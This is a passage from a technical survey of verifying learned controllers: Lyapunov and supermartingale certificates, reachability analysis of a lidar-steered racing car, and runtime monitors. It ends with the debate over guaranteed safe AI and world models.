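On the pendulum, their certified region covers 72 to 75 percent of a box of angles up to π and speeds up to 3, compared with 29 percent for the 2019 method and 23 percent for a classical linear controller. The hand-written controller from the start of this section has a level set, V ≤ 6.75, that fits inside the same box and covers 65 percent of it. This controller needs a torque of at most 12.8, and the level set is still invariant under the disturbances that Wei and colleagues assume. The pendulum is useful for testing the tools, but controlling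 it doesn't require a neural network.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli also found that V need not be a complicated network. They compared six types of V for a pendulum that a controller corrects every 0.05 seconds. After the verified box was extended ring by ring without retraining, the PLNet certified an average area of 821, a plain quadratic function 324 and an ordinary network 194. All five runs succeeded for each of these three, and training and proof together took 3 to 5 minutes. On a second task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic function did best, with 56 against 24 for the PLNet. The training box for the pendulum allows angles up to 12 radians, almost two full turns. The model treats a rod that has turned once and stands upright as far from the target, so part of the pendulum area measures how well the controller can unwind the rod.

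The 2026 competition for network verifiers included LSNC-ReLU, a Lyapunov benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team proposed. It consists of a controller and a Lyapunov function for a 2D quadrotor, and in each task the verifier has to check the stability condition in a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Most competing tools cannot handle the sines and cosines in the equations of motion, so the benchmark replaces the equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation. To extend it to the original equations, someone would have to bound the approximation error and treat it as a disturbance, as Wei and colleagues suggest for any inexact model.

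### What each additional variable costs

Splitting boxes becomes expensive quickly as the number of state variables grows. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for a pendulum, a million for a 2D quadrotor and a trillion for a quadrotor that moves in all three dimensions, which has 12 state variables. Wei and colleagues measured how long the decrease check takes for small two-layer versions of V:

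| System | State variables | dReal | Wei and colleagues' verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 16 min, or no result within 1 h | 0.7 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | no result within 4 h | 13 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | no result within 6 h | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | no result within 12 h | 9.5 h |

Going from four variables to six multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. The verifier is faster than dReal partly because it uses the slope and curvature of V as well as its values. If it used only a limit on how fast the function can change, halving the permitted error would multiply the number of boxes by up to 2ⁿ for n variables, or 256 for the robot arm. With slopes and a limit on curvature, the factor is at most 2^(n/2), or 16 for the arm, which still grows exponentially with n.

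The size of the region matters as much as the number of variables. In the two-stage study, α,β-CROWN needed 21 hours for the cart with the pole, compared with 13 seconds in the table. But that study's region is about 640 times larger, and the two carts may differ in mass and length, so these times can't be used to tell which verifier is better. In Wei and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN completed the decrease check only for the pendulum and ran into numerical errors on the other systems.

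For the quadrotor with 12 state variables, the two-stage method trained a controller in all five training runs, but longer searches kept finding states where V does not decrease. The evidence for convergence is over a million simulated runs, all of which reached the target. An even grid of a million points in 12 dimensions has only about three values per variable.

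## Control under random disturbance: guarantees that hold with a probability

Wei and colleagues proved that their pendulum stays near upright under every disturbance of up to 0.1 newton metres. A worst-case proof like this fails if any possible disturbance is strong enough to knock the pendulum over, even one that almost never happens. Engineers then want to know how likely the pendulum is to stay up, so they use a model that draws each round's disturbance at random from a known probability distribution.

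If a worst-case proof shows that a round is certainly safe and can be repeated forever, the controller is safe forever. This doesn't hold when each round is only very probably safe, because the risk accumulates. Suppose that in every round, whatever the state, the noise causes a failure with a probability of one in a million. A controller that acts ten times a second then has a 96.5 percent chance of running for an hour without failure, 42 percent for a day and 0.2 percent for a week. The chance that it never fails is zero. With a thousandfold smaller risk per round, it would have the same 42 percent chance of lasting a thousand days, but it would still eventually fail. The chance of never failing is positive only if the risk shrinks so quickly that the risks of all rounds add up to a finite number, for example because the system settles in a region that the noise can't push it out of.

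### The chance of ever reaching a bad state

The probabilistic counterpart of a Lyapunov function is a supermartingale, a quantity that may rise in any single step but whose expected next value is never above its present value.

Take a robot on a slippery ramp, with its dock at one end and a drop 10 metres from the dock. In each round it moves 1 metre towards the dock with probability 2/3 and slides back 1 metre with probability 1/3. Let x be its distance from the dock, and let V(x) = 2ˣ. The expected next value is

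```
(2/3)·2^(x−1) + (1/3)·2^(x+1)  =  (1/3)·2^x + (2/3)·2^x  =  2^x
```

so V is a supermartingale. The robot starts at x = 3, where V is 8, and at the drop V is 1,024. Suppose it stops when it reaches the dock or the drop. After n rounds, the expected value of V is still at most 8. The runs that have reached the drop by then have V = 1,024, and no run has a negative V, so

```
1024 · P(drop within n rounds)  ≤  8
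```

The chance of reaching the drop within n rounds is therefore at most 0.78 percent. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it also holds for a run of unlimited length. The exact chance is 7/1023, or 0.68 percent. In general, if V is a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at V(x₀), then for every λ > 0

```
P(V ever reaches λ)  ≤  V(x₀)/λ
```

### Conditions for safety, arrival and both

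Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, turned this bound into a certificate for reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe set with probability at least p:

```
V(x) ≥ 0                       for every state
V(x) ≤ 1                       for every starting state
V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p)               for every unsafe state
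E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε    for every state outside the target
                               with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p)
```

Here E is the expected value over the noise, and ε is a positive constant. By the general bound, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. Every other run reaches the target, because V can't fall by ε per round on average forever without becoming negative. If there is an unsafe set, the method can't prove p = 1, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at that value.

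For safety alone, there is no target and ε must be 0. Such a V proves that, with probability at least p, the system never enters the unsafe set. If a shock can cause failure with at least some fixed positive probability from every state, as in the one-in-a-million example, no such V exists for any positive p. Normally distributed noise often has this effect because it is unbounded.

Proving only that the system reaches the target does not require the two conditions on starting and unsafe states, but V must fall by at least ε on average in each round that starts outside the target. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, used such functions, called ranking supermartingales, to prove that a controlled system reaches the target with probability one. The expected number of rounds is at most V(x₀)/ε,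 and the chance of needing t rounds or more is at most V(x₀)/(ε·t). Convergence also requires the system to stay in the target, so they assume that noise can never push it out.

For the robot on the ramp, three choices of V lead to different conclusions:

| V(x) | Average change per round | Chance of reaching the drop | Average number of rounds until dock or drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1/3 | at most 30% | at most 9 |
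| 2ˣ | 0 | at most 0.78% | no bound |
| 2ˣ + 0.01x | −0.0033 | at most 0.79% | at most 2,409 |

The last row, divided by its starting value of 8.03, satisfies the reach-avoid conditions for p = 99.2 percent. Reach-avoid certificates need both the rules for arrival and the rules for safety. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) traces the rules for arrival to supermartingale convergence theorems and the rules for safety to inequalities like the one above.

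### The pendulum with noise

Both studies by Lechner and Žikelić's group use a pendulum with random noise. The controller, or policy, is a network with two layers of 128 neurons each, trained by reinforcement learning. V is a second network. A verifier checks it and returns any violations for further training, as with the learned Lyapunov functions.

The check is harder than for a Lyapunov function because there is no known formula for the expected value of a neural network. An average over random samples can be too low, so it does not prove a bound. The verifier instead divides the range of the noise into small intervals, computes an upper bound on V over each, multiplies each bound by the interval's probability and adds the results. This sum is never below the true expected value. For example, if w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the method gives 0.385 for the average of w² with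 ten intervals and 0.338 with a hundred, while the true average is 0.333.

The verifier checks the states on a grid instead of splitting boxes as in branch and bound. At each grid point, V must fall by more than τ·K, where τ is the distance each grid point has to cover and K limits how fast the two sides of the condition can change with the state. The condition then holds between the grid points too. As with boxes, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the pendulum, which has two, Lechner and colleagues took 176 seconds to prove that it gets near upright with probability one.

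The reach-avoid study trained the policy and V together. The pendulum starts with an angle and a speed of at most 0.3 and has to bring both within 0.2. It must avoid angles beyond 0.6 at which it is still moving outwards. The noise shifts the angle by at most 0.01 radians per round, and small shifts are more likely than large ones. Žikelić and colleagues compared their certificate with one trained only for arrival, from which they read off a safety bound afterwards:

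| Task | Trained for arrival only | Trained for arrival and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Steering between two obstacles | no proof | 90.4% |

Each figure is the highest probability the method could prove, so the true probability may be higher. The pendulum's bound almost doubles for the same reason that 2ˣ + 0.01x gives a much better bound than x on the ramp. Training a certificate only for arrival does not push its value to be large at the unsafe states.

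A second experiment started from policies with only a fifth of the usual training. The method found no certificate for any task when the policy was fixed. When it could also change the policy, it proved guarantees that hold with probability 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for the obstacle task, but it still failed on the pendulum.

The 92.1 percent covers one trip to the target. If the noise later pushes the rod out of the target ten times, the guarantee that it recovers every time is only 44 percent, even if every recovery begins in a permitted starting state. The theorem also assumes that angle and speed never leave the range from −0.7 to 0.7. The unsafe set covers only part of the edge of this range, and with the published constants, full torque can change the speed by 8 in a single round, so this assumption needs a separate check for the trained policy.

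### Why 99.9999 percent is harder than 92

A certificate has to be steeper to guarantee a higher probability. On this pendulum, the nearest starting and unsafe states are 0.3 apart. For p = 92.1 percent, V has to rise from 1 to 12.7 over that distance, an average slope of 39. For p = 99.9999 percent, V has to rise to a million, an average slope of 3.3 million, which requires a correspondingly finer grid.

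Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. Its value only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, a slope of 46. The decrease condition becomes

```
ln E[e^V(next state)]  ≤  V(x) − ε
```

An error of d in V now changes e^V by a factor of e^d. The margin at each grid point is therefore proportional to the certificate's value there, whereas the old method used the same large margin everywhere. In an example with p = 99.99 percent, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser along each axis, which means over 3,600 times fewer points for two variables. Badings and colleagues also compute tighter limits on how fast a network's output can change, reducing the limit from 10 to 4 for a small example network.

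With both improvements, they consistently proved reach-avoid probabilities of up to 99.9999 percent for neural policies. This is enough for a task that ends on arrival, but if a system has to recover a million times, even the highest bound guarantees only a 37 percent chance that every recovery succeeds.

### Goals without an end

Reaching the charger once isn't enough for a patrol robot that has to return to it again and again. Its goal belongs to a large class called ω-regular, which also includes safety, arrival and rules such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Researchers usually add a small automaton that tracks progress towards the goal as the system runs. The goal then becomes a condition on which automaton states the run visits infinitely often.

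Earlier supermartingale certificates for the whole class of omega-regular goals worked only for goals that hold with probability one. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, gave the first that also work for goals that hold with a lower probability. In their running example, a number x starts between 2 and 3 and changes each round by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1. If x exceeds 100, it stops changing. The goal is for x to be zero or less infinitely often.

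Unless x exceeds 100, it keeps falling by 0.5 per round on average, so it can miss the goal only by exceeding 100. The function e^(1.5x) is a supermartingale for this system, so the chance of x ever exceeding 100 is at most e^4.5/e^150, which is less than 1 in 10⁶³. The proof combines this safety bound with an argument that x otherwise reaches the goal. Henzinger and colleagues automated the search for certificates when polynomials can describe both the system and the controller. They tested their method on random walks but not on neural controllers.

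If a search finds no certificate, the goal may fail, the search may have missed a certificate, or the rules may be too strict for any certificate to exist. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give an example of the last case. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The casino lends without limit, but tosses a coin biased against the gambler while the gambler is in debt. With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there forever.

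The gambler is certain to go into debt eventually, but the expected number of tosses until then is infinite. A ranking supermartingale would imply a finite expected number, so none exists. Abate and Ichtchenko prove that more flexible rules always suffice for ω-regular goals that hold with probability one, if the system has at most countably many states, as the gambler's does. For goals that hold with a lower probability, the rules can prove a bound as close to the true probability as desired. Their method of splitting a goal into safety and arrival parts also works for continuous states such as a pendulum's angle, but their proof that a certificate exists does not cover such states. The work is purely theoretical.

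Reinforcement learning may already supply most of a certificate, because it often estimates a value function, which is the total discounted reward a policy can expect from each state. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 in every round it spends in the target and never leaves once there, and each round of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value is 10 in the target and 10·0.9³ = 7.29 three rounds away. The shortfall from 10 is then 2.71, and it decreases like a ranking function, to 1.9, 1 and 0 over the next three rounds.

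*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy's value function can serve as a supermartingale certificate for any ω-regular goal that the policy meets with probability one, given suitable rewards and a bound on the expected time to reach the rewarded states. The theorems cover continuous states, but the experiments use a small grid world where the value function could be calculated exactly. A neural network would only approximate the value function, and a verifier would still have to check the result.

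### If the noise distribution is wrong

All these proofs assume the noise distribution is known exactly. Suppose the robot on the ramp slides back with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3. On average, 2ˣ then grows by 10 percent per round, so the proof no longer applies. The actual chance of reaching the drop is 4.2 percent, more than five times the proven bound of 0.78 percent.

A designer who knows only a range for the slide probability can use a looser certificate. The function 1.5ˣ is a supermartingale for every probability up to 0.4, so the chance of reaching the drop is at most 5.9 percent in all those cases.

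The proofs also assume that the noise in each round is independent of the noise in earlier rounds, so the guarantee can fail even if the noise model has the right average. Suppose the ramp is wet on a third of days, and the robot always slides on wet days and never on dry ones. It still slides in a third of all rounds, but it goes over the drop on every wet day. Gusts of wind and worn motors also cause disturbances that last for many rounds.

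Rare events are the hardest part of the distribution to measure. If engineers record two million rounds (56 hours at ten rounds per second) without a gust that could knock the rod over, they still cannot rule out a rate of one such gust per million rounds at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a recording of this length would contain no such gust 13.5 percent of the time. This is the same failure rate that left a 42 percent chance of getting through a day. A proved bound of 99.9999 percent therefore depends on events that may never occur in the data used to build the model.

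### Monitoring a certificate during operation

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests the certificate while the system runs, because the assumed distribution of the disturbances may be wrong or may change. In a system without noise, a single round in which a Lyapunov function fails to fall refutes the proof, but with noise V often rises by chance, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many rounds.

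In their example, a robot climbs 1 centimetre towards a target each round or, with probability 1/4, slips back 1 centimetre. The certificate V is the distance to the target, which should fall by half a centimetre per round on average. The monitor keeps a fictitious account, starting at 1, and bets each round that V will fall too slowly. With a stake of half the account, a slip multiplies the account by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips with probability 1/4, the average factor is 1, so the account is a supermartingale. By the same inequality as before, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however long the monitor runs.

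If a steeper slope makes the robot slip every other round, the robot makes no progress on average. The account then typically grows by a factor of 1.375 · 0.875 ≈ 1.2 every two rounds, and the alarm comes after about 32 rounds. The monitor needs no noise distribution, only a limit on how far V can fall in one round.

The real monitors adjust their stakes to past observations. The version that gives more weight to observations from similar states did best on three control systems in which the researchers could calculate exactly when the certificate failed. They ran each changed system 50 times:

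| Change to the system | Share of rounds in which the certificate fails | Runs with an alarm | Median delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 25% | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% less heating | 38% | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | – |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 16 | – |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 2,264 |

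The weaker linear controller violates the decrease condition in every round, but a 5 percent change is small compared with the noise, and most runs end without an alarm.

Giacobbe and colleagues also monitored 16 neural controllers with certificates from the logarithmic method under changed conditions. The same monitor raised an alarm in 43 percent of runs, compared with about 11 percent for simpler versions. Nobody calculated how often these certificates failed, so the other 57 percent may include missed violations as well as runs in which the certificate still held. An alarm doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, since a different certificate might still prove it safe.

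A correct alarm can still come too late. At ten rounds per second, the shortest median delay in the table is more than a minute. That may be soon enough for a building's heating, but not for a pendulum that can fall over in about a second.

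## A small racing car: a bounded-time proof and a real track

For each infinite-horizon guarantee so far, a person or a search first had to find something such as a braking envelope, a Lyapunov function or a supermartingale. Without one, engineers can still use reachability analysis, which starts from the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set containing every state the system can be in after one round, then after two, and so on up to a fixed time. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe until then. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a one-tenth-scale racing car that a neural network steers using laser measurements. They proved for several networks that the car keeps away from the walls of a corridor for seven seconds. When they drove the real car, two of the proved networks crashed in 18 of 20 runs.

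### Why the sets grow

The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so tools enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a range for each variable. Any excess in one enclosure carries over to the next. For example, suppose the robot that covers half its remaining distance p to the wall in each one-second round starts between 99 and 101 metres away. A simple tool computes the range of possible speeds, 49.5 to 50.5 metres per second, and then subtracts it from the range of positions. The smallest result is 99 − 50.5 = 48.5 metres and the largest is 101 − 49.5 = 51.5 metres.

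| Round | True range of p (m) | Computed range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 101 | 99 to 101 |
| 1 | 49.5 to 50.5 | 48.5 to 51.5 |
| 2 | 24.75 to 25.25 | 22.75 to 27.25 |
| 3 | 12.38 to 12.63 | 9.13 to 15.88 |
| 4 | 6.19 to 6.31 | 1.19 to 11.31 |
| 5 | 3.09 to 3.16 | −4.47 to 10.72 |

The true range halves in width every round, while the computed range becomes 1.5 times wider. In round 5 the computed range extends past the wall, so the tool can no longer prove that the robot is safe.

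The excess comes from including impossible runs, such as the one that gives 48.5, in which the robot is 99 metres away but drives at the speed meant for 101. Linear bounds keep the relation v = 0.5p and so leave no excess here, though with a network they still add a small error in each round. The pendulum proofs used them for the same reason. *Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, a tool that computes plain ranges by default and switches to linear bounds only for rounds in which the safety check fails.

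The shape of the enclosure can also make it grow. Suppose each round rotates a point in a plane by 45 degrees around the origin. A square of starting states rotates with it, but a tool that uses upright boxes has to draw a larger box around the tilted square, with sides 1.41 times as long. The next round then rotates this larger box. After eight rounds every state is back where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times too long. Smaller turns make the problem worse, and a full circle in one-degree rounds gives a factor of about 480. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. CLIPPER uses upright boxes, and its developers name wrapping as the likely reason it did worse than a tool with more flexible shapes on benchmarks with turning vehicles.

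Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps, but the amount of computation rises quickly. If the simple tool splits the robot's two-metre starting range into ten pieces and analyses each separately, it does ten times the work, and its proof fails in round 7 instead of round 5.

### From a fixed time to any time

A bounded calculation can still lead to a guarantee without a time limit. Suppose the set of states computed for round 12 lies entirely inside the set for round 9. Then anything that can happen after round 12 could already happen after round 9, and the sets for rounds 9 to 11 together form an invariant. For this argument to hold, the plant and controller must behave the same way at all times, and the limits on disturbances must not change. The tool must also compute each set from the whole of the previous one. A tool that links its bounds back to the starting states may leave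 out successors of states that are in the previous set but that no run reaches.

The computed sets do not always return inside an earlier set without help. For example, the robot described earlier aims for a point half a metre from the wall, with errors of up to 0.25 metres per second in its speed. If it starts between 99 and 101 metres away, it is between 0.77 and 1.78 metres from the wall after seven rounds. The lower limit keeps halving after that, so no later set lies inside an earlier one. But an engineer can widen the set to 0 to 2 metres and compute one more round from there. The result is 0 to 1.5 metres, which lies inside the widened set, so eight rounds of calculation prove that the robot never goes through the wall. The simple tool from the table can't complete this last check, because it would compute a range of −1 to 2.5 metres, which extends beyond the widened set.

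### What the tools could prove in 2026

The competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on requires no such final check. Its benchmarks all end after a fixed time, between 0.4 and 40 seconds, and have two to 12 state variables. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons. The four tools of 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Five of the 12 benchmarks give an idea of what they can do:

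| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | three tools found a violation |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 10 s | only CORA proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no tool proved it in full |

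For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved the property only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each of six variables. The network that balances the pole acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and each action can enlarge the enclosure. CORA succeeded after cutting every starting range to 40 percent of its length.

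The docking spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the port. It appears to do so in simulations, but CORA's enclosure grows so fast that the proof fails, and JuliaReach succeeds only when the range of starting speeds is halved. Even a full proof would cover just the beginning of the approach, because the nearest starting point is more than five minutes from the port at the highest permitted speed.

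The tools solved essentially the same benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025, though some were faster. JuliaReach now needs 14 minutes instead of 40 for one proof about a double pendulum. In its developers' tests on a version of the 2025 benchmarks where time advances in steps, CLIPPER handled ten of 12 tasks, compared with eight for CORA. It was often much faster than older tools of its type. For a car that drives to a target in 50 rounds, it took 79 seconds, compared with four and a half hours for one of these tools and 13 seconds for CORA. CLIPPER can split the sets of later rounds as well as the starting set. With the same number of pieces, this made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on the two benchmarks tested. None of the six tools in this comparison solved the quadrotor or the docking task.

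Some tools avoid accumulating error by giving a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube, whose enclosure contains all runs only up to a confidence level that the user chooses.

Small changes to the model can reverse the verification result. CORA verified the continuous-time version of the quadrotor benchmark but not the stepwise version. A pendulum network meets its specification if it acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which models the network as acting continuously, found a run that violates the specification. In a benchmark based on the aircraft networks, the pilot's aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second. The encounter is safe if the pilot always accelerates with medium strength, but unsafe if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft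 closest together.

### A car that steers by laser

The racing car can reach 40 miles per hour, but Ivanov and colleagues kept the throttle constant, which limited it to about 2.4 metres per second. The four state variables in their model are the car's two position coordinates, its speed and its heading. They ignored the small angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, because the tools couldn't handle the formula for it and leaving it out hardly changed the predictions.

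The car's only sensor is a lidar, which measures the distance to the first obstacle along each of 1,081 laser rays covering 270 degrees. It was reliable up to 5 metres. The car drives through corridors that form a square, so the model can calculate every reading from the car's position and heading. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ.

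This formula makes the readings hard to enclose. Suppose the wall is 0.75 metres away and the car turns by one degree. A ray perpendicular to the wall lengthens by a tenth of a millimetre, but a ray 80 degrees from the perpendicular lengthens from 4.32 to 4.79 metres. Near a corner, a slight turn can also move a ray from one wall to another. The tool then has to follow both cases, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays.

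The networks have two layers of 64 or 128 neurons, and most take only 21 of the rays as input. Ten times a second, each network outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. Ivanov and colleagues trained them with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and the later TD3. The reward included a small penalty for sharp steering, because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

A tool called Verisig then had to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 steering commands. In that time, the car speeds up, takes one turn and gets about halfway down the next corridor. It may start anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, which Verisig cut into 40 pieces, or into 100 or 200 if the proof failed. For the networks with 21 lidar rays, each piece took between one and two and a half hours on average. Only about a tenth of the total time went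 into the network, and the rest went into the motion of the car and especially the lidar.

Verisig verified seven of the 12 networks with 21 rays. For a network with 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 pieces, and it failed on both networks with 61 rays.

These proofs end in the second corridor. For them to cover any number of laps, the car would have to enter each new corridor in a state within the proved starting set. It doesn't, because it starts slowly and finishes the turn at top speed. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that future work use the track's repeating structure so that long runs need no separate proof.

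### The real corridor

The researchers then drove each of the 12 networks with 21 rays in a real corridor of the same dimensions as the model. Each network made ten seven-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the corridor as it was. The table counts runs without a collision:

| Networks | Surfaces covered | Corridor unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
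| DDPG, not proved (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The lidar caused the difference between the two columns. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, no echo comes back, and the wall seems to have a gap there. The few crashes in the covered corridor also came from lidar faults that the covers had not eliminated. Similar crashes appeared in simulation when the researchers removed five rays near the corner. With those rays missing, one of the proved DDPG networks was safe in only 24 percent of runs, compared with 75 percent for a TD3 network. The researchers could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

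Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when there are no reflections. Their results show that the model was good under those conditions, but not that proved networks are safer than the others. With the surfaces covered, the proved networks were safe in 91 percent of runs and the others in 90 percent. In the unchanged corridor, the training algorithm mattered far more than the proof. TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks in 22 of 60. The difficulty of the proofs was a warning sign, though. Both proved DDPG networks needed the finer pieces, which suggests that they react strongly to small changes in their input.

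### Putting sensor errors into the model

A proof can cover bad readings if the model allows for them. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the controller sees the true state plus an error within known limits. Their method works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which the worst possible errors could cause a failure before a fixed time. If the controller is a neural network, a verifier first bounds the commands the network could give for any reading within the error limits, and the analysis then assumes the worst of these commands. They applied the method to a rover and to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway.

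Lin and colleagues point out that the limits can always be made wide enough to include every error, though wider limits make the result more cautious. On the racing car, a lost ray reads 5 metres whatever the true distance, so the limits would have to span almost the whole range of the sensor. If every ray could fail at once, the readings would carry no information and no network could be verified. A useful model has to limit how many rays fail, or where, and the right limit depends on the surfaces in the particular building.

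### A proof about a model

The crashes illustrate a general objection to formal verification, that a proof covers a model and the world may differ from it. This objection has become important in the debate about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees. These rest on a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model. The proofs about learned controllers already have this form, with the equations of the plant as the world model.

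Their main argument is that testing cannot replace a world model. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only as long as conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to the car. Every safety method depends on assumptions like this, but a world model makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them, as regulators do in other safety-critical industries. The racing car's model, for example, included a formula for the assumption that every ray returns the true distance, and the researchers could test that assumption by covering the walls.

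Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has such a proof for any machine in the physical world. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this ruled out only certain internal program faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk. Dickson adds that a buyer cannot easily check whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour "over short periods of time".

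The racing car supports the part about approximations. The part about short periods is wrong within a model, where an invariant covers any length of time, but it partly applies to the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls towards zero as n grows, like the chance of a run without failure in the section on random disturbance. The formula treats any model error as a possible failure, so it is pessimistic for a controller whose proof includes a margin. But if the model may fail at any moment, an infinite-horizon proof cannot by itself give a positive probability of staying safe forever.

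*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be true without being exact. A safety proof may need only a model that limits a temperature to less than 50 degrees, without giving its actual value. At least in simpler cases, this answers Dickson's argument that the most serious threats would require simulations of entire human bodies. The antibiotic proof needed only a limit on how far each dose raises the concentration, not a model of the patient's cells. But proving that such a limit is true is the hard part. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beats most human players, but the approximation has no certified error bound.

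Work from 2025 and 2026 leaves this gap open. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and notes that they are still hard to build. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software agents, argues that people can close the gap between model and world for a fixed claim in a limited domain, but cannot in general certify that it is closed in an open, changing world. A corridor with covered walls is a limited domain of this kind.

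*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) warns that a game-playing program's model can predict every move correctly in randomly sampled games and still be wrong in the rare positions that a skilled player seeks out. A car model fitted to ordinary driving can have the same problem, because the safety proof depends on emergency braking, which ordinary driving rarely includes.

### Checking the model while driving

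If nobody can prove that the model will stay accurate, the system can still check it during operation, as Bohrer and colleagues did for their simulated robot. After each command, a monitor computes the range in which the next measurement should fall and checks whether it does. If it doesn't, some assumption was false. The ModelPlex monitors in the cruise-control section instead test the controller's commands, and the monitors for probabilistic certificates may need thousands of rounds of evidence.

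The guarantees here are that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether the model is right. A comment under Ammann's reply calls monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", but that would be true only of an unconditional guarantee.

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so they propose a trustworthy backup that brings the car to a safe state. For a self-driving car, they suggest giving the backup a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

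Ammann describes a related design, the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller with a simple one. Let R be a set of safe states in which the simple controller provably keeps the plant forever. In each round, the system follows this rule:

```
if every state that the network's command can lead to is in R:
    apply the command
else:
    hand over to the simple controller
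```

By induction on the number of rounds, a system that starts in R never leaves it. The calculation looks ahead only one round, or two in the version Ammann describes, so the enclosure has little time to grow. The guarantee holds indefinitely and requires no proof about the network, which can be of any size. For the cruise controller, R is the set of states where the gap exceeds the braking distance, and the simple controller applies full braking.

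Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a way to use bounded proofs over a long period. The verifier approves the system for a limited time, and if it has not approved the next period before that time runs out, the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode. The safe mode again needs its own proof without a time limit.

### When the switch comes too late

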